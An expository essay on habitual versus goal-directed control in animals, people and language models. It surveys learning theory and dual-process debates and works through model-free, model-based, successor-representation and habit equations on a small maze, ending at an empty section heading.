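# Habitual and Deliberative Control in Brains and Machines, and How to Test Whether They Are Separate

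## Two kinds of control and the terms used to describe them

Many psychologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists hold that at least two kinds of control govern behaviour. Under habitual control, a familiar situation triggers the action usually taken in it. Under deliberative control, the person, animal or machine chooses by working out, at the time of decision, what each available action would lead to. Researchers have proposed versions of this division for rats pressing levers, people solving logic puzzles and, more recently, AI systems that answer questions with or without first writing out their reasoning.

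Someone who has just moved house can show both kinds of control. Drummond and Niv, in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, describe a person who can plan a new route home from work but who makes the wrong turn towards the old address while talking to a friend or listening to the radio. Taking the new route is a goal-directed action, chosen for the outcome the person expects and what that outcome is worth to them now. The wrong turn, towards a house the driver no longer has any reason to reach, is a habit, which is an action triggered by a situation in which the person has often performed it, whatever its outcome is now worth.

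Habits can still be precise. Drummond and Niv note that a person who walks home by habit turns left at the correct intersection, because the intersection itself triggers the turn. Reflexes and conditioned reactions are also automatic. A hand pulls back from a hot surface by reflex, without any learning. A dog that has often heard a bell before meals salivates at the bell, although nothing the dog does brings the food. O'Doherty, Cockburn and Pauli, in *Learning, Reward, and Decision Making*, group reflexes, conditioned reactions and habits together as stimulus-driven control. Of the three, only habits are instrumental, meaning that the animal learned them because they once got it something. Goal-directed actions are instrumental too, which is why experimenters compare them with habits so often.

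### Stimulus and response, or a map

The distinction grew out of a dispute about what animals learn when reward changes their behaviour. Thorndike (1911), in *Animal Intelligence*, proposed two laws. The law of effect is that a response closely followed by satisfaction becomes more firmly connected with the situation, and so more likely when the situation recurs. The law of exercise is that the connection also strengthens with the number of times the response has occurred in that situation. Thorndike also expected learning to be slower when the reward was delayed. He imagined four boxes whose doors open one, five, fifty and five hundred seconds after a cat turns a button, and expected the cat to learn a prompt escape fastest from the first and almost certainly never from the last.

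In this account, the reward strengthens the link between situation and response but does not become part of it, so the animal stores nothing of the form "turning the button gets me food". Thorndike rejected the view, held by many people at the time, that the idea of an act's result could by itself produce the act. He argued that the two laws account for all learning, including what passes for imitation and reasoning. By the definitions above, Thorndike's animals had instincts and habits but no goal-directed actions.

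Clark Hull, a psychologist at Yale, developed this view into the most detailed learning theory of its time, chiefly in *Principles of Behavior* (1943). According to the encyclopedia article *Hull, Clark L*, he held that a stimulus becomes bonded to a response only if reward follows, and that an event rewards an animal only if it reduces a drive such as hunger. The tendency to act is the strength of this bond, which Hull called habit strength, multiplied by the current drive. The multiplication made the theory hard to refute by casual observation. It predicts that a rat that has eaten its fill will run less eagerly towards food simply because its drive is low, without the rat thinking about food or what it is worth. To explain behaviour that looks purposeful, Hull proposed that a small part of the animal's response to the goal, such as chewing, comes to occur early in the sequence, and that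 the sensations it produces guide the animal onward.

Edward Tolman disagreed with the stimulus-response theorists, who compared the brain to a telephone switchboard that connects incoming signals to outgoing movements. He thought that a rat in a maze builds a cognitive map, a record of what leads where, and uses it to find its way. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, review the evidence that made this plausible. In the classic experiments on latent learning, experimenters let rats explore a maze that held no reward. When food later appeared, these rats took less time to learn the way to it than rats new to the maze. They had therefore learned something useful without reward, which Hull's 1943 theory ruled out. Another procedure used thirsty rats that had no shortage of salt. Some learned to press a lever for water and others for a sodium solution. When the experimenters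 then deprived the rats of salt, the second group pressed more than the first, even though the lever no longer delivered anything. Those rats had learned that the lever delivered salt while they still had enough of it.

Tolman and his supporters also watched rats at choice points, where the animals paused and looked back and forth as if trying out each path before taking one. Rats that did this more were better learners, and the pauses became rarer with training. Psychologists took the decline as a sign that control had passed from a search through the map to something more automatic. This was an early hint that both sides might be right about the same animal at different times.

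Histories often present Tolman's 1948 paper on cognitive maps as a break with behaviourism, the programme of explaining behaviour without appeal to inner thoughts. Delmore, in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that this reading badly distorts the paper by interpreting it through later psychology. The objection concerns what Tolman meant and does not affect the maze results.

Mazes were a poor place to settle the question, however. An experimenter cannot easily control which stimuli a moving rat responds to, and a rat may simply approach places it associates with food, whether or not approaching is what brings the food. From the 1980s the psychologist Anthony Dickinson, with Bernard Balleine and other colleagues, moved the dispute to simple acts such as pressing a lever and replaced the rival theories with definitions. In the form that Dolan and Dayan give, an instrumental action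 is goal-directed if it meets two criteria:

- it reflects knowledge of the relation between the action and its consequences;
- the animal wants the outcome at the moment of choice.

Experimenters can test each criterion with a manipulation. They can make the outcome worthless, a procedure called outcome devaluation, or break the causal link by delivering the food equally often with and without a press. Goal-directed pressing should fall in both cases. If pressing continues, it counts as a habit.

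These definitions ended the argument over which theory was true of animals in general. Rats with moderate training press less once the food loses its value, while rats with extensive training keep pressing, so Tolman's description fits the first group and Thorndike's the second. Dickinson and colleagues concluded that rats have both forms of control and that which one shows in their behaviour depends on the circumstances.

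### Two types of thinking

A separate tradition began with studies of how people solve reasoning puzzles. *Reasoning, Biases and Dual Processes* (2016) credits Peter Wason's reasoning tasks, above all one with four cards, with prompting the first dual-process theory of reasoning. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The participant sees, say, A, D, 3 and 7, along with the rule "if there is an A on one side, there is a 3 on the other", and must say which cards to turn over to find out whether the rule is true. The right answer is A and 7, because only an A paired with a number other than 3 would break the rule. Many people choose A and 3, the two cards that the rule mentions, and give logical-sounding reasons when asked to explain. In 1975 Wason and Jonathan Evans proposed that one process had made the choice and another had supplied the reason afterwards. *Dual-Processing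 Accounts of Reasoning, Judgment, and Social Cognition* (Evans, 2008) cites that work among studies suggesting that conscious reasoning often invents explanations for behaviour it did not produce.

Other fields arrived at similar divisions, often independently. Evans listed fourteen pairs of names for them, including automatic and controlled, impulsive and reflective, and experiential and rational. According to Sotala's *Dual Process Theory (System 1 & System 2)*, Keith Stanovich introduced System 1 and System 2 as generic labels in 1999, and Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* later made them famous. Evans and Stanovich stopped using the labels because they seem to imply that there are exactly two systems, which psychologists still dispute.

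They replaced these terms with an older pair, Type 1 and Type 2 processing. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, define Type 1 processing as autonomous, meaning it does not need working memory, the small store in which a person holds and manipulates information for a few seconds. Type 2 processing does need working memory, and it supports hypothetical thinking, in which a person imagines a situation while keeping it separate from what they believe is true. Type 1 processing is usually fast and Type 2 usually slow, but speed is not part of either definition, so response time alone cannot distinguish them. Evans and Stanovich list the belief that fast processing must be Type 1 among the fallacies of the field.

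Habits roughly correspond to Type 1 processes, though Evans and Stanovich count them as only one kind among several. Goal-directed actions are harder to equate with Type 2 processes. Under Dickinson's criteria, an action is goal-directed if it depends on knowledge of its outcome and on the outcome's current value. These criteria do not include working memory, and rats can meet them. Evidence for two kinds of reasoning in people is therefore not automatically evidence for two controllers of action, or vice versa.

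### Learning from reward, with and without a model

The most exact terms for the distinction come from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how any system can learn to choose the actions that bring it the most reward. A state is a situation, such as the driver on the way home waiting at a particular junction. An action is something the driver can do there, such as turning left. Each action leads to a new state, which may depend partly on chance. A reward is a number for how good the immediate result is. It can depend on the learner's needs. Water, for example, is worth more to a thirsty animal. A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state.

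The value of an action in a given state is the total reward that the learner can expect from then on if it takes that action. Turning into a slow, ugly street may bring no immediate reward but still have a high value because it leads home. A learner that knew the correct value of every action would only have to pick the action with the highest value at each junction. The difficulty is finding these values, and there are two broad ways to do it.

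A model-free learner stores an estimate of each action's value in each state, but no record of what the action leads to. After every turn, it compares the value it expected with the immediate reward plus the estimated value of the junction it has reached. The difference is the reward prediction error. The learner raises its estimate for that turn if the result was better than expected and lowers it if the result was worse. After enough trips, the estimates approach the true values. Researchers call such a stored estimate a cached value because it does not change until the learner tries the action again.

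Model-based control stores a map instead of these finished estimates. The map, which is the "model" in the name, records which state each action leads to and what reward each state offers. To make a decision, the learner runs through possible sequences of actions in the map, adds up the rewards along each, and takes the first step of the best one. Tolman described his rats as doing something similar.

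Suppose the driver hears on the radio that the usual road is closed. A model-based learner changes one entry in its map and plans another way home before setting off. A model-free learner cannot use the news. Its estimate for the usual road is a single number that sums up everything that has followed from taking it, and, as Drummond and Niv explain, the learner stores nothing that identifies which part of the sum the closure affects. It has to drive to the barrier and get a worse result than expected before any estimate changes. The same holds if the road is open but the house at the end of it now belongs to someone else.

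Planning is flexible, but searching through every sequence of turns takes time and computation, and the number of sequences grows quickly with the length of the trip. If the learner stops the search early, its values may be wrong. Looking up a cached value takes almost no time or computation, but the value is accurate only after a great deal of experience. O'Doherty and colleagues suggest that this trade-off is one reason brains might keep both methods. Planning helps a predator stalk its prey, but prey that notices the predator is better off running immediately.

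Daw, Niv and Dayan used this vocabulary in their 2005 paper *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* to analyse the brain's apparent surplus of controllers. They treated goal-directed action as the product of model-based control and habit as the product of model-free learning. The proposal was so influential that many papers now use the two pairs of terms as synonyms, but it remains a hypothesis about how brains produce the behaviour that Dickinson defined. Model-free learning matches habit only loosely. Thorndike's habit is a bare link from a situation to a response, with no estimate of what the response is worth, whereas a model-free learner stores and compares such estimates. Dolan and Dayan also describe the two methods as ends of a spectrum, which allows for learners that store more than a cached value and less than a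 full map.

### Language models, chains of thought and the two modes

A neural network is a computer program made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds up the results and passes a number on to the next layer. A training procedure sets the weights by comparing the network's output with the desired output on a vast number of examples and repeatedly adjusting every weight slightly to reduce the error. A language model is a large neural network trained to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a large amount of text. It writes by predicting one token, adding it to the text and predicting again. Further training, some of it reinforcement learning, teaches it to follow instructions and solve problems. The "model" in "language model" is the trained network itself, not the map of actions and consequences that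 "model-based" refers to. Whether a language model contains such a map is an open question for each network.

A typical language model passes its input through the same fixed number of layers for each token, and some problems need more steps than that allows. One way around this limit is a chain of thought, which is text the model writes for itself while working out an answer. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next, so the text can carry results forward, much as scratch paper does for a person. Many developers now offer a single language model with two settings. In thinking mode, the model writes an extended chain of thought before it answers, and in direct mode, it answers without one. Both modes use the same weights, so although they invite comparison with slow and fast thinking, the setting changes only what the network writes before the answer.

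### Why two ways of behaving are not enough

The driver's wrong turn may have come from a separate habitual controller, or from a single controller that always plans but, because the driver was distracted, planned a route to the old address. In the second case, the error would be in the plan's goal. Before the move, a habit and a plan would both have taken the driver to the same house by the same road, so two controllers would have looked like one. Everyday behaviour seldom distinguishes these possibilities, so a test has to create a situation in which they predict different actions.

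Even then, the result needs interpretation, because experimenters usually identify a habit by a lack of change, when the action continues after its outcome has lost its value. An animal would also continue if it did not notice the change in value or did not connect it with the lever. *Hierarchical Action Control* notes that habits are clearly defined in theory, but "demonstrating that an action is a habit is not straightforward." The difficulty is plainer with a language model, because anyone can produce two styles of answer by changing a setting, and this does not show whether anything inside the network is divided in the same way. The question for an animal, a person or an AI system is therefore whether two separable controllers produce the two kinds of behaviour. Answering it takes a series of tests, each of which rules out some of the ways a single mechanism could produce the same result.

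## Deciding what the claim of two systems means

Before running any test, a researcher must decide what would count as having two controllers. Writers often treat at least five distinctions as one, though each depends on a different fact. *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning*, for instance, contrasts "fast, reflexive, habitual, unconscious responding" with slow, goal-directed, conscious deliberation. It calls them System 1 and System 2 and associates them with model-free and model-based learning.

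| Distinction | What decides which side a case falls on |
|---|---|
| Habitual and goal-directed | Whether the action depends on its link to an outcome and on what that outcome is worth now |
| Model-free and model-based | Whether the learner stores only values, or computes them from a map of what leads to what |
| Fast and slow | How long the response takes |
| Automatic and controlled | Whether the process runs without intention, attention or effort, and whether the person can stop it |
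| Procedural and declarative | Whether the knowledge shows only in performance, as in riding a bicycle, or the person can also state it, as with the name of a capital city |

### Where the five distinctions come apart

Someone types a familiar password to open an account, and would not bother if the account had closed. The keystrokes still come fast, each one triggering the next. *Hierarchical Action Control* proposes that a goal-directed process evaluates and selects such a sequence of movements, and stimulus-response links carry it out. The resulting action is both fast and goal-directed. Whether it is also a habit depends on whether we mean the whole sequence or a single keystroke.

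Automatic processes need not be faster than controlled ones either. Shiffrin, Schneider and Logan make this point in a commentary on De Neys's *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (2023), using experiments in which people search a display for a target. At first people check the objects one by one, so the search takes longer when there are more of them. If the target stays the same through long practice, it begins to attract attention automatically. But when the display holds only one object, a controlled check can be faster than the automatic process.

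Model-based control can stop depending on effort. In *Model-Based Reasoning in Humans Becomes Automatic with Training*, Economides, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2015) had people play a game in which a first choice usually, but not always, led to a particular second choice. They used each player's decisions to estimate a weight between 0 (purely model-free) and 1 (purely model-based). In one group of 22, a second task that required remembering pairs of numbers lowered the weight by 0.12 on the first day. Another 23 people practiced the game for two days without the second task, and adding it afterward did not measurably change their weight. One of several explanations the paper offers is that trained players do the calculation after each round and store the result. The choice itself might then draw on a cached value that a model had produced.

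Experiments also separate habits from model-free learning. *Beyond dichotomies in reinforcement learning* (Collins and Cockburn, 2020) reports that people who act in a more goal-directed way also tend to choose in a more model-based way, but that researchers have struggled to find the matching relation between habits and model-free choice. Researchers can easily detect model-free choice in the laboratory but have trouble producing robust habits there. One possible reason is that some habits involve no stored values.

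Finally, an educated adult can say at once which city the Statue of Liberty is in. That knowledge is declarative, but recalling it takes no deliberation. Conversely, rats can act in a goal-directed way, although they cannot state anything.

### Defining features and features that merely accompany them

Critics have used such mismatches to argue against dual-process theories as a whole. In *Two Is Not Always Better Than One* (2009), Keren and Schul doubted that the features said to mark the two systems are "uniquely and perfectly correlated" (quoted in Evans and Stanovich). Kruglanski and Gigerenzer made the same objection in 2011 by counting combinations. Six either-or features can combine in 2⁶, or 64, ways, but a theory in which all six are perfectly correlated allows only two of them.

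Evans and Stanovich reply that they know of no theorist who has claimed such a perfect alignment. They argue that one property is enough if it reliably divides the two types, and they propose the need for working memory. The other features tend to follow from it. Working memory holds little and handles it in sequence, so thinking that relies on it is usually slow, and people with more capacity usually do it better. The theory also predicts where these associations should fail. For example, people with higher cognitive ability do better on the abstract version of Wason's card task, but this advantage largely disappears in certain realistic versions, where everyday knowledge helps people choose the right cards without much effort.

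The reply answers the arithmetic, but it leaves dual-process theorists with a smaller claim. A slow, conscious or correct answer no longer shows that Type 2 processing produced it, so an experimenter has to test whether the answer depended on working memory. Sorensen (2016), in *The Unity of Higher Cognition*, thinks this gives up too much. The two types were interesting largely because one feature of a process would let a psychologist predict the others, just as knowing that an animal is a mammal lets a biologist predict how it feeds its young. Sorensen takes up what the philosopher Richard Samuels called the crossover problem, that many processes have features from both lists. For example, people compare the sizes of familiar Arabic numerals automatically and in about 200 milliseconds, although the numerals are far too recent for this process to have evolved. A theorist can drop one unreliable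 feature from the lists, but if most features cross over, little remains for two underlying systems to explain.

Melnikoff and Bargh went further in *The Mythical Number Two* (2018) by showing that "automatic" itself combines several properties that need not occur together. *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* recounts their example, a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think that the ball costs 10 cents, though the answer is 5. They cannot control this first thought, since no experiment has found a way to make them think of 8 or 13 cents instead. But the thought is intentional, because it comes only to someone who is trying to solve the puzzle.

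Pennycook and colleagues replied in *The Insidious Number Two* (2018) that current theorists had already rejected the view under attack. That is fair for the claim that the features align perfectly, but the bat-and-ball example also bears on the narrower definition. Stanovich describes Type 1 processes as mandatory once their trigger appears and independent of high-level control. The thought of 10 cents needs little working memory but depends on a high-level goal, so a process can have one of the two defining features of Type 1 processing without the other.

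### One process with more or less effort

Single-process theorists accept that people sometimes think harder than at other times and deny that this takes two kinds of process. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer argue that intuitive and deliberate judgements both apply rules. Their test case is belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. In experiments that Evans, Barston and Pollard published in 1983, participants judged whether conclusions followed from premises:

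| Argument | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 89% accepted it | 56% accepted it |
| Invalid | 71% accepted it | 10% accepted it |

Both logic and belief clearly affect the answers. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer see two rules in conflict, and Evans and Stanovich concede that the figures alone show only two sources of influence. Their evidence for two systems is that logical accuracy falls and belief bias grows when people must hurry or hold something else in memory. If the task had simply become harder, people would guess more, which would weaken both influences. Evans and Stanovich add that different brain regions are active when people answer by belief and when they answer by logic.

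A defender of a single-process theory can say that people under pressure fall back on rules that take less effort. Evans and Stanovich find this implausible given the range of evidence, but the hurried answers do not rule it out. They also hold that people can be more or less careful within Type 2 processing, so a continuum of effort is not evidence against two types. *Only One?* (2013), a single-process response, objects that Evans and Stanovich's own model, in which a quick default answer stands unless reasoning intervenes, looks much like the single-process theory they oppose. Sorensen would prefer the simpler theory if it explains the results equally well. To decide between the theories, an experimenter needs a case in which putting more effort into one process would produce a different answer from switching to another process.

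### De Neys on when people start and stop deliberating

Many dual-process theories assume that only deliberation can produce the correct answer to problems such as the bat and ball. De Neys calls this assumption exclusivity and criticises it. In one test, participants answer immediately, either under a deadline, while remembering something else, or both, and then answer again with no time limit. Those whose final answer is correct have usually given the same answer the first time. In a large study by Lawson, Larrick and Soll that De Neys cites, limiting deliberation lowered accuracy on a range of such problems only from 62% to 52%. De Neys acknowledges that no deadline can rule out brief deliberation, so these results count against exclusivity but do not strictly refute it.

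Another argument concerns how a person knows when to deliberate. If deliberation alone could find the correct answer, a person would have to deliberate first to notice that intuition had gone wrong. Running both processes all the time would avoid this circularity, but it would waste effort on easy problems, and the person would have to wait for the slow process before trusting the fast one's answer.

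De Neys therefore proposes that intuition can supply both the tempting answer and the correct one, the latter because years of schooling and practice have made it automatic. Each intuition has a strength between 0 and 1. Uncertainty depends on how close the two strengths are:

U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|

Deliberation starts when the uncertainty U rises above a threshold and stops when U falls below it. Suppose the threshold is 0.6. Intuitions with strengths of 0.9 and 0.3 give an uncertainty of 0.4, so the person gives the stronger answer without deliberating. Strengths of 0.8 and 0.7 give an uncertainty of 0.9, so the person starts to deliberate. If the person then finds a reason against the second answer and its strength drops to 0.3, uncertainty falls to 0.5 and deliberation ends. A problem that prompts no intuition has an uncertainty of 1, so the person deliberates.

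In this formula, two weak intuitions create as much uncertainty as two strong ones. De Neys suggests correcting this by multiplying U by both strengths, but then a problem that prompts no intuition would have an uncertainty of 0 and would never lead to deliberation. De Neys presents the model as unfinished and notes that there is little direct evidence that practice produces the correct intuitions.

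Sherman and Klein reject the whole framework in one of the 34 commentaries that accompany the article. They point to memory tasks in which people rely on a feeling of familiarity only after deliberate recollection fails, the reverse of the order De Neys assumes. Detecting a conflict also seems to take attention and effort. They argue that no result could count against the model if a theorist can always attribute the detection to some unmeasured intuitive routine. Instead of sorting processes into two types, they would measure each process and the conditions under which it works. Driving is hard to sort this way, because a practised driver needs little effort but still has to intend to drive.

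Sirota accepts most of the model but argues that if a problem stayed unresolved, uncertainty would remain above the threshold and the person would deliberate forever. The model therefore needs to include motivation, including the wish to stop thinking. Shiffrin, Schneider and Logan defend the broad distinction as one between knowledge in long-term memory and control processes in short-term memory. They consider this distinction imprecise but well supported.

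De Neys intends the model to work whether intuition and deliberation differ in kind or only in degree. The model could therefore be entirely right about when people deliberate without settling how many systems there are.

### Why equations do not settle the matter

The exact equations for model-free and model-based learning may not resolve these disputes. Collins and Cockburn credit the equations with successes, above all in explaining the activity of brain cells that release dopamine, but warn against treating the two algorithms as two mental processes.

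They argue in part that each algorithm can produce the behaviour associated with the other. A planner with an outdated map or goal can look habitual, like the driver who plans a route to the old address. A model-free learner can adapt like a planner if it also has working memory or a suitable way of representing situations, such as the successor representation, a stored prediction of which states will follow. Some behaviour comes from neither algorithm. A person may follow a simple rule of repeating any choice that was just rewarded and abandoning any that was not, but an analysis with only two categories will assign the rule to one of them.

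Model-based and model-free algorithms also both consist of smaller operations, some of which they share. Planning requires knowledge of what leads to what, an estimate of what each outcome is worth and a search through the possibilities. A model-free learner also has to assign a value to a reward such as a slice of apple, divide the world into distinct situations and have some rule for choosing between values. If a drug makes people's choices less model-based, it may have affected their memory of what leads to what, their search or their valuation of the outcome. Collins and Cockburn recommend studying these components directly, along with others that belong to neither algorithm.

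This argument means we cannot infer the number of controllers from a score that places behaviour between model-free and model-based. A brain could still contain two controllers that share a valuation process.

### Three strengths of separation

Gawronski, Sherman and Trope (2014), in *Two of What?*, distinguish research on which inputs produce which outputs, and under what conditions, from research on the steps in between. If we add claims about physical parts, "two systems" can be a claim of three strengths, from weakest to strongest: two patterns of input and output, two processes that produce them, or two physical parts that carry out those processes.

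Behavioural separation means that behaviour shows two patterns, each appearing under conditions an experimenter can specify. Demonstrating it requires a manipulation that reliably replaces one pattern with the other rather than just adding errors. A single mechanism can meet this standard. For example, a chess program plays very differently when it looks one move ahead than when it looks twenty moves ahead, although it follows the same procedure both times.

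Algorithmic separation means that two different computations produce the behaviour, using different stored information or different steps. To support this claim, a researcher must write down both computations and find a situation in which they lead to different choices. They must also show that neither a single computation given more or less time nor a simple rule of thumb fits the choices equally well. Even then, both computations may run on the same parts, just as one processor can run two unrelated programs.

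Two parts are structurally separate if a change to either can leave the other working. Scans that show different regions active during two tasks are suggestive, but activity in a region does not show that the task needs it. Showing separation requires intervening on the parts, ideally to find a double dissociation, in which damage to one part impairs only the first ability and damage to another impairs only the second. Shiffrin, Schneider and Logan report that strokes in the right parietal cortex can severely impair controlled processing while sparing automatic processing, which is half of a double dissociation. Structural separation does not establish algorithmic separation. Two identical calculators are separate parts, and each works when the other is broken, but they perform the same computation.

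Evans and Stanovich claim that the two types of processing differ in behaviour and also engage distinct cognitive and neural systems, though they expect Type 1 processing to involve many systems. The changes in belief bias under time pressure support two patterns of behaviour. The brain scans are relevant to the claims about distinct systems, but they do not show that those systems work independently.

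### Are language models System 1?

A popular view is that language models are System 1 and that reasoning adds System 2. *Roles of LLMs in the Overall Mental Architecture* (Sun, 2024) gives a version that does not depend on speed. It distinguishes implicit processes, which include intuition and instinct, from explicit ones. Implicit processes are approximate and use distributed representations, where a pattern of activity across many units represents something. Explicit processes are precise and operate on symbols, as in applying a rule of logic step by step. In Sun's account, language models capture human intuition, and a complete mind also needs an explicit, symbolic component.

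For the first half of this claim, Sun cites experiments in which language models behaved like people. Dasgupta and colleagues found in 2022 that a model showed belief bias, judging arguments more accurately when the logically correct conclusion was also believable. In another experiment, a model predicted what someone with a false belief would do 74.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for people. These experiments show similar behaviour, but Sun's claim is about algorithms. Belief bias is particularly weak evidence for it, because dual-process theorists attribute the bias in people to a mixture of both types of processing. Finding the same bias in a model therefore cannot show that the model has only the intuitive type.

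The second half relies on weaknesses in abstract reasoning and planning. *Exploring the Computational Necessity of Dual Processes for Intelligence* (Riedmiller, 2025) also treats failures at formal reasoning as a sign that neural networks are System 1, and uses computational complexity theory to argue that they need a symbolic partner. Current language models are far better at formal reasoning than the models these arguments describe, which removes much of the behavioural evidence that a component is missing. However, a good answer does not show whether the network reached it by manipulating symbols.

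Sun reports a rival view that language models will come to capture symbolic processes as they improve and will need nothing else. The title of *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* suggests another reading, in which deliberation is a series of intuitive steps with a memory to hold the results. In a language model, the chain of thought would be the memory and the same network would produce every step, so no second kind of reasoner would be necessary.

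Each of the three strengths of the claim requires different evidence. Behavioural separation requires only that thinking mode and direct mode reliably give different patterns of answers. Algorithmic separation requires evidence that the network computes its answer differently when it writes out its reasoning. If it repeats the same kind of step with more room to store results, the working-memory reading fits better. The two modes are not evidence of structural separation, because both use the same weights. To show structural separation, a researcher would have to find two parts of the network and disable each without disabling the other. In the combined system that Sun recommends, the language model and the symbolic component would be separate by design, but this would not show whether the language model already contained both kinds of process.

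## Writing down what each system computes

A test for algorithmic separation begins with the equations for each candidate computation. The main candidates are model-free learning, model-based evaluation, the successor representation, and a habit that strengthens with repetition regardless of reward. A small maze is enough to distinguish them.

Suppose a rat starts each trip at a junction. Turning left leads through corridor 1 to room A, where the food is worth 10. Turning right leads through corridor 2 to room B, where the food is worth 5. The corridors are empty, and the rat can only walk forward in them. During training, the rat tries both directions but goes left more often.

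### From numbers to choices

All four methods give each action a number, and a choice rule turns the numbers into behaviour. Researchers often use the softmax rule:

P(a) = exp(β × Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β × Q(s, b))

P(a) is the probability of choosing action a, s is the current state, and Q(s, a) is the number for taking action a in that state. Exp raises the constant e, about 2.72, to the power in the brackets, which makes every result positive. Σ_b adds up the results for all actions b available in s. β controls how closely choices follow the numbers. If left has the number 10 and right has 5, the rat goes left half the time when β is 0, 73% of the time when β is 0.2 and more than 99% of the time when β is 1. From here on, "goes left" means that left has the higher number.

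### Model-free temporal-difference learning

Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, set out the standard equations for the first three methods. A model-free learner stores Q(s, a) and corrects it after every step:

δ = r + γ × max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × δ

The new state is s′, and r is the reward the learner receives for reaching it. The term max_b Q(s′, b) is the highest value the learner has stored for any action in the new state, or 0 if the trip has ended. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, but it is 1 in the maze example, so they count in full. The result δ is the reward prediction error. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, is the share of the error that the learner corrects in each update, and the arrow means "replace with". The method gets its name from comparing estimates made at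 successive moments.

Suppose all the values start at 0 and α is 0.5. On the first trip left, the rat enters corridor 1, which is empty and from which it expects nothing, so the value of turning left stays at 0. It then finds food worth 10 in room A, and the value of walking on from corridor 1 rises to 5. On the second trip, turning left leads to a corridor now worth 5, so the value of turning left rises to 2.5. On the third trip, it rises to 5. After many trips, the value of turning left approaches 10 and the value of turning right approaches 5. Information about a room therefore moves back towards the junction one step at a time, and only if the rat walks the route.

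### Model-based evaluation

A model-based learner stores T(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s′), the reward it expects on entering s′. After each step, it adjusts T towards the transition that occurred and R towards the reward it received. It does not need to store Q, because it can work out the values when it has to choose:

Q(s, a) = Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) × (R(s′) + γ × max_b Q(s′, b))

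The sum covers every state s′ that the action might lead to. Q appears on both sides because the value of an action depends on the values of the actions that can follow it. In the maze, turning left always leads to corridor 1, which holds nothing, and walking on from there always leads to room A. The value of left is therefore 0 + 10 = 10, and the value of right is 0 + 5 = 5.

This calculation is short only because the maze is small. Value iteration, a general method, applies the equation to every state in repeated sweeps until the values settle. According to Carvalho and colleagues, the work in each sweep grows with the number of actions times the square of the number of states, so each sweep of a maze with ten times as many places takes a hundred times as much work. Tree search saves effort by looking ahead only from the current state.

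### The successor representation

The successor representation stores how often each place is likely to follow an action. M(s, a, x) is the number of future visits to place x that the learner expects after taking action a in state s, with later visits counting for less if γ is below 1. After each step, the learner updates this number for every place x:

M(s, a, x) ← M(s, a, x) + α × (I(x) + γ × M(s′, a′, x) − M(s, a, x))

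I(x) is 1 if the learner has just arrived in x and 0 otherwise, and a′ is the action it takes next. The learner also stores the reward R(x) for each place. To choose, it multiplies each expected number of visits by the reward and adds up the results:

Q(s, a) = Σ_x M(s, a, x) × R(x)

After training, M for turning left is 1 for corridor 1 and room A, and 0 for corridor 2 and room B. The value of turning left is (1 × 0) + (1 × 10) = 10. The learner gets the same answer as the planner without searching, but its entry for turning left records only that room A will follow, not that corridor 1 leads there.

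The entries also depend on how the learner usually behaves. In an example grid maze from Carvalho and colleagues, the expected number of visits to one square is 0.16 for a learner that wanders at random and 0.66 for one that heads straight for the goal.

The update for M is the model-free update with visits in place of rewards. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* points out that choices that look model-based might therefore come from much the same computations as model-free learning.

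### A habit strengthened by repetition

Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig proposed that habits form through repetition alone and tested the idea in a computer simulation. Shenhav summed up its basic implication in The Brown Daily Herald's *Study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward* (2019) as "repeating an action will lead you to do that more". For the habit system, the proposal essentially keeps Thorndike's law of exercise and drops his law of effect.

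A simple equation of this kind appears in Collins (2025), *A habit and working memory model*. Each time the learner takes action a in state s, the strength H of that action increases:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α × (1 − H(s, a))

The same softmax rule then chooses between actions, with H in place of Q. The equation has no reward term. The term in brackets is an action prediction error, which is 1 for the action taken minus how strongly the learner expected that action. If H starts at 0 and α is 0.1, twenty left turns bring the strength of left to 0.88, and five right turns bring that of right to 0.41. The rat now tends to go left, but only because something else made it go left more often during training.

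### Two changes to the maze

After training, all four learners go left. The experimenter then makes the food in room A worthless and places the rat directly in room A to discover this, so the rat does not pass through the junction or a corridor.

In a separate test, the food keeps its original worth but the corridors swap rooms, so corridor 1 leads to room B and corridor 2 to room A. The rat learns this by starting trips in the corridors, again without passing through the junction. Going right would now earn 10 instead of 5.

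The table gives each learner's numbers for left and right when it returns to the junction.

| Learner | After training | Room A becomes worthless | The corridors swap rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free | 10 and 5: left | 10 and 5: left | 10 and 5: left |
| Value-free habit | 0.88 and 0.41: left | 0.88 and 0.41: left | 0.88 and 0.41: left |
| Successor representation | 10 and 5: left | 0 and 5: right | 10 and 5: left |
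| Model-based | 10 and 5: left | 0 and 5: right | 5 and 10: right |

The model-free learner revises its values for the two corridors after the swap, but its values for the turns at the junction change only when it makes those turns. The habit learner has not turned left or right either, so its strengths stay the same.

The successor learner adapts when room A becomes worthless because it stores rewards separately. It changes R(A) to 0, which changes every value that depends on room A. After the swap, it updates the entries in M for the corridors, but its entry for turning left still predicts room A. Only the model-based learner combines the old link from the junction to corridor 1 with the new link from corridor 1 to room B.

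An animal that stops working for a worthless outcome may therefore be using a successor representation instead of planning. An animal that continues may be relying on cached values or on a habit with no values at all. To distinguish cached values from habit, the experimenter can let the rat keep walking to the empty room. With α at 0.5, the model-free value of left stays at 10 on the first trip, then falls to 7.5, 5 and 3.1, so after four trips the rat prefers right. Under the habit equation, the same trips raise the strength of left from 0.88 to 0.92.

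### How people respond to the two changes

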